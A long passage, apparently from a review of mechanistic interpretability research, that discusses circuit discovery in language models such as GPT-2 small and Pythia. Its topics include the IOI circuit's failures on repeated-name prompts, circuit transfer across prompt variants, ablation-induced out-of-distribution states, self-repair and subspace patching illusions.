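It is less clear why training produces such heads. They may correct overconfidence, as Wang and colleagues speculated, and L10H7 does lower a measure of GPT-2 small's overconfidence that most other heads raise. They may instead develop to correct crude copying by earlier components. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) offers some support for the second theory. Early in training, Pythia-160M favors the repeated name in IOI sentences and chooses correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time. Heads that copy this name are already active, but the head that later suppresses it most gives the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention. In models with 160 million to 1 billion weights, putting this head's final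 weights into the early model produced between 35% and 68% of the improvement that training would eventually bring. The order in which the heads develop fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because a head that corrected overconfidence might also develop late.

### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic components is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two numbers can hold only two perpendicular directions, but three features, A, B and C, can still share them if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and then applies ReLU. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the other two, which gives these readings:

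| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the unwanted −0.5 readings for B and C become zero, so all the readings are perfect. When A and B are both present, they interfere with each other. When all three are present, their vectors cancel and the network loses all information about them. Because two numbers represent three features, at least one number must respond to more than one feature and will look polysemantic.

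Superposition is a good tradeoff if features rarely occur together. If features A and B each occur independently in 1% of inputs, both occur in only one input in 10,000. A new prompt that combines features that rarely or never occurred together in the training texts could therefore cause interference that there was little training pressure to reduce.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated concepts, from superposition, which is only one possible cause. Each attention head in GPT-2 small writes its output through 64 numbers, so it could do two jobs in a simpler way, by using some of the numbers for one job and the rest for the other without overlap.

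The successor head also fits the simplest version of the theory poorly. If functions share a component because they rarely coincide, acronyms and sequences should appear in separate contexts. Gould and colleagues point out that these contexts can overlap, because a model might continue "the First Limited Corporation," with either "Second" or "FLC".

### Do heads in larger models have more functions?

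*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in passages from four novels. It excluded attention sinks and sorted the remaining attention into 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. By this measure, only one head was close to having a single operation, and 1,005 had no dominant one. In the median head, the most common operation received 23% of the attention.

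The result depends heavily on the categories. When Oskin merged the 12 operations into four families, 191 heads did almost nothing but attend to nearby tokens. Several of the original categories are just distances, such as 17 to 64 tokens back. A head like L10H7 would probably look mixed by this measure, because the word it suppresses can be at any distance.

How much attention a head gives to a word can also be a poor guide to the head's effect. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found this in four models with 1 to 9 billion weights, in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They studied words that a model can translate only by using a clue elsewhere in the text, such as "it", whose German translation depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. When they forced a head to put 99% of its attention on the clue, some heads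 improved the models' choices for several kinds of clue. However, the amount of attention a head normally gave to a clue did not reliably indicate whether more would help. The "general-purpose" heads can evidently contribute to several tasks, but a model may not benefit if it doesn't direct their attention to the clue.

The evidence conflicts on whether attention heads behave more consistently across inputs in larger models. The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale as larger models pack more functions into each head. But Elhelo and Geva studied the weights of six models and found that smaller models tended to put more relations on a single head. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared heads that help to work out the meaning of ambiguous words. When the researchers changed a word's position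 or part of speech, these heads kept their behaviour much better in a model with 410 million weights than in one with 14 million. The heads in the smaller model may have a more basic function that happens to help with ambiguous words.

These findings could be partly compatible. Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so each head can handle fewer of the relations on a fixed list than a head in a small model. Its heads may also have many functions that aren't on the list. Elhelo and Geva's removal tests suggest that some functions share heads more than others. Removing the heads for country capitals left accuracy on control tasks unchanged at about 90%, while removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives lowered it from 92% to 63%.

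## Does a circuit found on one kind of prompt explain the others?

In the three-step account of how GPT-2 small handles IOI, the model discards any name that occurs more than once. The account therefore predicts that if both names occur twice, the model will discard both and have no basis for choosing between them. Nobody used such prompts to develop the account.

### Repeating both names

Nainani and colleagues tested this with two new kinds of prompt. A DoubleIO prompt adds "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice. A TripleIO prompt also adds "Mary sat on a bench". This makes "Mary" the most repeated name, so even a rule modified to discard only the most repeated name would give the wrong answer, "John".

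GPT-2 small still tends to answer "Mary". Its average logit difference on DoubleIO prompts is 2.118, and a difference of that size on a single prompt would make "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". The IOI circuit has an even stronger preference for "Mary" when it runs alone, with averages in place of everything outside it:

| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Full model's logit difference | Faithfulness |
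|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

On TripleIO prompts, the circuit overstates the model's preference by a factor of more than two and a half. Judged by its answers alone, it would seem to generalise very well, but a circuit is supposed to explain the model, so it should also match the strength of the model's preference.

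Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the procedure for running the circuit alone. The IOI circuit consists of heads at particular positions. Only "John" is repeated in the original prompts, so the circuit includes the paths from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but not the corresponding paths from other words. The procedure replaces the signals on those other paths with averages. In a DoubleIO prompt, this removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads then receive information about only one repeated name, "John", and steer the name-movers away from it.

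Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject. It is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, this head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much. The isolated circuit succeeds because the researchers who defined it had unintentionally already picked out the name to avoid. The original prompts could not have exposed this, since they repeat only one name.

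The researchers then looked for the circuits that the full model uses on the new prompts. They restored the missing paths from the second "Mary", which lowered the isolated circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO from 2.722 to 1.621. They also repeated the original study's path patching and found no important new heads. The DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits have the same 26 heads as the IOI circuit and include all 110 of its edges. DoubleIO adds 10 edges and TripleIO adds 20, so the edge overlap is about 92% (110/120) for DoubleIO and 85% (110/130) for TripleIO.

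The circuit's components carry over to the new prompts much better than its algorithm does. When both names repeat, the S-inhibition heads receive signals about both, and the model has to favour one. Nainani and colleagues partly explain which name it favours by pointing to a previous-token head that attends mostly to whichever name came first. The model does better when that name is "Mary". They do not explain the rest, and the new circuits are less complete than the original, recovering less than 80% of the model's logit difference.

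### The worst cases on familiar prompts

A circuit can also fail on prompts of the kind researchers used to find it, and an average score can hide these large individual errors. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. Two of the circuits, IOI and later-years, are in GPT-2 small. The third, from a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs, predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function (its docstring).

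For each task, they combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave a million pairs. They ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, replaced the values on all other edges with those from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's predictions:

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
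| Later years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the average KL divergences are far from zero, which would indicate a perfect match. This is consistent with the IOI circuit's faithfulness of about 0.9, because that score compares only the logits of two names, while KL divergence covers every possible next token. The test was also harsher than usual because the corrupted prompt could change the object and place as well as the names.

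The worst pairs suggest what the circuits lack. For IOI, they often involve a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace), and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in such sentences. In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the corrupted prompt was the same function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word was not in the ordinary prompt. The word must have arrived through components outside the circuit, which apparently matter more for this task than the original study suggested.

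The later-years circuit had no comparable failures. In its ten worst pairs, the circuit and the model always gave the same most likely answer. As expected, the divergence was highest when the real start year was late in the century and the corrupted one was early, because few two-digit numbers are above 94 and almost all are above 01. The later-years circuit is thus the one that best matches the model on its original task, even though it also runs on sentences where it gives the wrong answer. This is possible because faithfulness measures whether the circuit agrees with the model, not whether the model's answer is correct.

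Testing more prompts can limit the risk of missing a bad case, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many are necessary. Suppose researchers want an upper limit for the 95th percentile of the divergence. They can draw n independent samples and take a slightly higher percentile of the sample, such as the 96th. If ε is the margin between the two percentiles (here 0.01), the probability that this value is at least as high as the true 95th percentile is at least

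1 − exp(−2nε²).

With this formula, 95% confidence requires about 15,000 samples, but an exact calculation reduces the number to 1,282. The guarantee covers only the distribution the samples came from. The IOI prompts in this study mention just eight objects, so testing more pairs from the same distribution would not show how the circuit handles other objects.

### Simplified models outside the training range

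Researchers also simplify models without removing components, for example by reducing an attention head's queries and keys to a few dimensions to plot them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such simplifications still match the original model on inputs outside its training distribution.

Transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer were trained on strings of correctly nested brackets of 20 types, with at most ten levels of nesting. The main task was to predict the type of a closing bracket at least ten positions after its matching opening bracket. The three main kinds of test string were new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, strings with new patterns, and strings with deeper nesting than in training. The original models were perfect on the familiar patterns,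 nearly perfect on the new ones and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

Friedman and colleagues then tried three ways of simplifying the second attention head. The first projected its queries and keys onto the few directions that best described them on 1,000 training strings. The second sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each with its cluster's centre. The third made the head put all its attention on the best-matching position instead of spreading it.

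With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but its predictions often differed on new patterns, where the original still did almost perfectly. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The model simplified with undivided attention had the opposite fault. It was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper strings, though it matched the original on every other test. This simplification doesn't depend on any sample of data, so fitting the description to the training strings can't be the only problem. A close match on one new kind of input also didn't guarantee a match on another.

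Larger models that predict the next character of computer code showed similar gaps. Simplified versions of models trained on Java were less faithful on other programming languages than on Java. The gaps were larger on predictions that depend on using one feature precisely, such as matching a bracket, and smaller where many nearby clues point to the same character.

### Does a rephrased prompt use another circuit?

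GPT-2 reuses the IOI heads when a prompt repeats both names, but that doesn't show whether it reuses them under other changes of wording. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much circuits vary within a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher) argues that models use different circuits for different sentence templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao) also reports evidence of several mechanisms within a single task. But Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits with different edges and found no reliable evidence that they perform different computations.

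| Study | What varied within a task | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | Which edges the circuits share | Some groups of templates share almost none |
| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity or subject matter | Faithfulness of one variant's circuit on another variant | Many circuits transfer in only one direction |
| Makou and colleagues | How common the words are | Accuracy of one condition's circuit on another condition | Circuits transfer broadly |

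Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M prompts for three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), subject–verb agreement and predicting a later year. They found a separate circuit for each prompt and measured how many edges the circuits shared. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

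This shows that the search selected different edges, but not that one template's circuit would fail on another's prompts. Wu and colleagues, however, tried to use a circuit found on one sentence to make the model favour plural verbs in another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

Training a model to have very few nonzero weights might force different templates to share one circuit. In the models tested, circuits for different templates did overlap more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the models may have been using the same few components for everything.

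### Testing circuits on other variants

Rai and colleagues ran the missing transfer test on a larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and "entity binding", in which a prompt says which object is in which box and then asks about one box. The variants differed in ways such as having three people instead of two, passive instead of active sentences, or letters instead of names. For each variant, the researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They then compared the circuit with another variant's own circuit, on that other variant's prompts:

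shortfall = faithfulness of the other variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the transferred circuit.

They counted a transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the random variation in their measurements. They made 136 comparisons between pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
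| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits transferred less well between positions that were further apart.

The seven pairs without transfer in either direction are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. The mechanism for one variant may include everything the other needs, as a circuit for adding three numbers might include what a model needs to add two. Or the two mechanisms may be different and only partly overlap.

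One could not have told from the edges alone which circuits transfer. The median edge overlap (IoU) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred. The drop to 0.45 is modest compared with the difference in behaviour.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Makou and colleagues kept the task and prompt layout the same and varied only word frequency. In their copying task, the model reads a random sequence of five words followed by a sixth word. After ten other words, the first five appear again, and the model has to predict the sixth. In four conditions, the words came from different frequency bands, based on how often each word occurs in the Pythia models' training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands in natural proportions. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition for each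 of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

Changing the band changes the circuit only slightly more than repeating the extraction on new examples from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the average IoU is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The circuits still show some signs of specialising. In four of the five models, circuits for rarer words are larger, and circuits from the same band consistently share more edges than circuits from different bands.

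Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added one band's extra edges to this core. If those edges did something specific to the band, they should help mainly on its own words. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, so

transfer efficiency = 0.733 / 0.756 ≈ 97%.

The strict core performs poorly by itself, with only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But a looser core, containing every edge that appears in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Different extractions evidently leave out different replaceable edges, so requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions removes too many.

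The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the final position of one prompt with its value from another prompt, from either the same band or a different one, and checked whether the model then predicted the other prompt's word. The four larger models did so in at least 94% of cases, and the rate was almost the same within bands as between them.

Broad transfer could also mean that the tests can't detect different mechanisms. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue indicating which to use. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, removing the later attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing the later MLPs did the reverse. These six models therefore used different components for the two rules.

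The usual tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average IoU of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. A circuit found for one rule was only 58% accurate on the other, where choosing randomly between the two rules' answers would score 50%. This comparison makes the failure to find specialisation among the frequency bands more convincing, although a small model trained on two deliberately separate rules is an easy case for these tests.

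### Do the findings conflict?

The measurements conflict much less than the conclusions do. Makou and colleagues varied words in a fixed layout, while the other two groups varied the structure or content of the prompt. On the task most similar to Makou and colleagues', completing repeated sequences, Rai and colleagues found that circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs. Both of these groups therefore have evidence that models use much the same circuit to copy different material.

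The same applies to subject–verb agreement, where Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests and found that edges from one band were 94% to 99% as useful in others. They varied how common the nouns were but used only one sentence pattern, so their result is compatible with the two groups of templates that Wu and colleagues found.

It does weaken one inference Wu and colleagues draw. Circuits with an IoU of 0.37 can be interchangeable, so low overlap alone doesn't show that a model processes two templates differently. The circuits for their two groups of templates overlapped much less than that, and the substantial overlap within each group makes random variation an unlikely explanation. But a search could consistently return different edges of one redundant mechanism for different templates, and only a transfer test would reveal this.

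The studies also use different criteria for success. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands had 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands had only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might have counted this as one-way transfer, and so as possible evidence of different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. Circuit size can't explain the one-way transfers between variants in Rai and colleagues' study, because all of those circuits contained the same share of edges.

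The choice of search method may also matter. When Makou and colleagues made EAP-IG circuits the same size as their ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits had at most 15% accuracy on the copying task in every model but the smallest. A circuit can fail on a new variant just because it is missing parts. This probably doesn't fully explain the entity-binding results, because a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts is missing little of what is needed for those prompts.

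The results suggest that changing the words in a prompt rarely changes the mechanism, but changing the prompt's structure sometimes does. The evidence for the effect of structure is weaker, since only seven of the 136 pairs failed in both directions.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Different circuits can be equally good explanations of the same behaviour, a problem called non-identifiability. Suppose a model has two components, A and B, that each output 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and its answer is

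output = min(1, A + B).

Component A is active when a name repeats, and B is active when any word repeats. Researchers study the model on prompts in which only names repeat, and try each component alone with the other set to zero:

| Prompt | Full model | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing repeats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A name repeats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another word repeats (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

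Circuits A and B are equally faithful on the discovery set, so the researchers have no reason to prefer either. To find the difference, they would have to test a prompt in which another word repeats. The same problem arose when training the two-weight unit.

More testing doesn't always help. If B also responded only to names, each component alone would match the full model on every possible prompt. Either would then be enough to predict the model's answers, but stopping the behaviour would require removing both.

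Even when the circuit is known, it can be unclear which algorithm it implements. The exclusive-or function, for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. Both give the right answer for all four possible inputs, so testing more inputs can't distinguish them. They differ only in their intermediate results.

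Researchers can use interchange interventions to look for those intermediate results inside the network, but they may find more than one answer. Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the usual standards. The study found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed interventions on the same network. The number of explanations grew dramatically with network size. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, but the 75 copying circuits suggest that the ambiguity persists at larger scales.

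### Separating mechanisms from descriptions

When two circuits differ, rerunning the search on new prompts of the same kind is a sensible first step, because it shows how much the edges vary when nothing important has changed. Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the extractions. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from the same band.

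The next step is to test whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt also works on another. The test has to run in both directions, because transfer often works in only one. It should keep only the circuit's selected edges, since a more permissive test that keeps other edges too can greatly inflate the circuit's accuracy.

Tests of whether a circuit transfers need to compare it with the full model as well as with the right answer. On TripleIO prompts, the isolated IOI circuit would pass a test of accuracy, although it misrepresents what GPT-2 does. It fails a test of faithfulness, which compares it with the full model, even though GPT-2 uses all the same heads on those prompts. A circuit can therefore fail to transfer because it lacks a few connections to familiar components.

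Successful transfer doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism either. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks that Llama-3.1 8B handles with different circuits. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mix of both kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the circuit found for each task separately. It shared 28% of its edges with both separate circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. The faithfulness scores alone were not enough to detect that the search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit.

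Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges matter most for each one before searching for circuits. In all seven cases where neither circuit transferred, this mostly separated the two variants without using their labels. In the other cases, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the method seems to detect only the clearest differences.

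Selective removal gives stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. If removing one group of components damages only the first behaviour and removing another group damages only the second, the model must be using different components for the two behaviours. Makou and colleagues had this evidence for their two-rule models before they searched for circuits. Such evidence is harder to get for a large model, where backup components can hide the effect of a removal.

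Even these tests can miss finer differences. ACDC, as Makou and colleagues used it, keeps or removes a connection at all positions at once, so two kinds of prompt could use the same connection at different positions and still appear to share a circuit. They also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same name-mover head can carry different internal signals for different IOI templates while still copying the answer. Whether this counts as one mechanism or several depends on how detailed a description has to be. A label such as "copies the name" covers all the templates, but it doesn't specify which signals direct the head to the right name in each one.

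## Can the tests themselves create unfamiliar conditions?

Much of the evidence about what components do comes from changing a network while it runs. These changes can put the network into an internal state that no input produces. Later components then receive activations outside the training distribution, even if the prompt is ordinary, and may not behave as they normally do. This risk arose when the averages around the isolated IOI circuit removed the signal that "Mary" was repeated.

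### An average that never occurs

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. To find out how much x₁ matters, researchers replace it with its mean, 0.5. When x₂ is 1, the unit now outputs 0.5, a value the next layer never receives from it in normal operation.

Training has not determined what the next layer does with 0.5. These three versions of it behave identically on every real input:

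| Next layer's output for u | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · ReLU(u − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| min(1, 2u) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks depend on x₁ in exactly the same way, but when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, ablating x₁ appears to remove the whole output in the first network, half of it in the second and none in the third.

Zero ablation gives the next layer a familiar value here only because x₁ is often zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zero ablation can take a model far out of distribution, while using averages or resampled values keeps it closer to its usual activations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation.

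Resampling uses only values that x₁ takes in real data, but it can combine them with other values in new ways. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal in real data, resampling could produce x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1, which never occurs there. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is nearly unavoidable when researchers patch individual coordinates. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

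### Choosing the least harmful replacement

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can damage a model's predictions. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value supplies misleading information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or make components conflict in a way that never arose in training.

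Only deletion measures the component's importance, so Li and Janson try to minimise spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. They find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean output. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't do better than the best constant in it.

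Li and Janson compared the damage from different ablations of single heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, it did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The optimal constant contains no more information about the individual prompt than the other replacements do, so they attribute the extra damage to spoofing, in which the replacement value itself disrupts later computation. By this measure, spoofing causes most of the damage recorded by the three common methods, and the loss of the component's information causes less.

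However, optimal ablation doesn't guarantee a familiar state. In the two-input example, suppose the next layer passes u on unchanged and the loss is the squared error. The best constant for x₁ is then 0.5, the same value that produced the unfamiliar output. It gives an average error of 0.125, compared with 0.25 for zero ablation or resampling. If the next layer instead computes min(1, 2u), the best constant is 0.25, which x₁ also never takes.

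### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed the name-movers in the IOI circuit, other heads took over the copying. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.8. Then

self-repair = direct contribution − fall in the logit = 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2,

so changes elsewhere have made up for 60% of the loss.

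In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated one whole attention layer in a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's most likely answer. Both effects occurred in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout would be an obvious cause of backups, so its absence makes self-repair harder to explain.

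Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to individual heads and the full range of pretraining text. They replaced each head's output with a resampled one on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Many later layers showed self-repair, but its size varied between heads and it rarely restored the output exactly. One cause is the normalisation step before the logits, which rescales the residual stream and so enlarges what is left if removing a head makes the stream smaller. Another is a sparse set of neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write, and erase less when those components write less.

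Copy suppression has a similar effect. In one IOI setting, McDougall and colleagues found that negative heads accounted for 39% of self-repair.

### Compensation or a standing counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablation were already opposing the signal it removes, whereas the word "repair" suggests that they change their behaviour in response to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer.

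Instead of removing these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their signal gradually. They paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value. If a neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the partner's value. They then measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the right answer at each dose. A backup that switches on only after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

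contribution = baseline + γλ.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2 9B, for example, lowered the right answer's advantage by 2.1 in the unmodified model but raised it by 3.9 when the core signal was strongly reversed. Lines fitted to results at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. On IOI, the method could test ten heads in GPT-2 small. Seven followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

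This also shows how unevenly a standard ablation can affect statements. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting the activation to zero gives the true statement a dose of 2(0 − 4)/(6 − 2) = −2, which is beyond the false statement's normal value. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but not for every pair.

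The evidence is narrow. Apart from IOI, Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and selected directions whose weights were visibly linked to words about truth. They also certify the straight-line law only for doses between −1 and 1, so it may not hold for the zero ablation in this example. Within these limits, most of the directions they tested seem to perform a fixed operation on an altered input, so no component has to detect the damage. Researchers can still easily misjudge the removed component's importance, because removing it changes what the counterweights do.

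### Patching one direction

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the opposite error, in which patching makes an irrelevant part of a network appear to carry a signal. This can happen when researchers patch only the part of an activation vector that lies along a chosen direction.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero. The table shows two ways of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

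| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₁ and h₂ equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches produce the expected 5, but the second does so through h₂, which no input activates. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs sets the size of the patch, and h₂ passes its effect to the output. Makelov and colleagues call the route through h₂ a dormant pathway.

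They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search (DAS), trying to find where the model stores the order of the two names in IOI sentences. One search covered the neurons of the MLP in layer 8, and another covered the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. A fall of more than 100% in this table means that the average logit difference reversed:

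| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

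Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right answer, but patching a single direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect through later weights eliminated most of this change. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a signal in the MLP that the model doesn't normally use. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

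### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this effect will be common in MLPs but object to calling it an illusion. They think it reflects how networks represent information across many units. Activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the output of the next weights, so a faithful direction may contain some of this variation.

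They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' test can reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, the part of the h₃ direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so h₃ itself looks like an illusion. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. When it is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 again. The suspect direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two in this network.

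The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues consider a search to have failed if the direction it finds changes only 4.2% of answers, whatever its effect on the logit difference. A model's confidence in an answer could fall from 50.5% to 50.25%, which would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of concern in their paper by noting that several components often share a signal, so three components that each had an effect of this size could together change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may have learned only to return the other answer.

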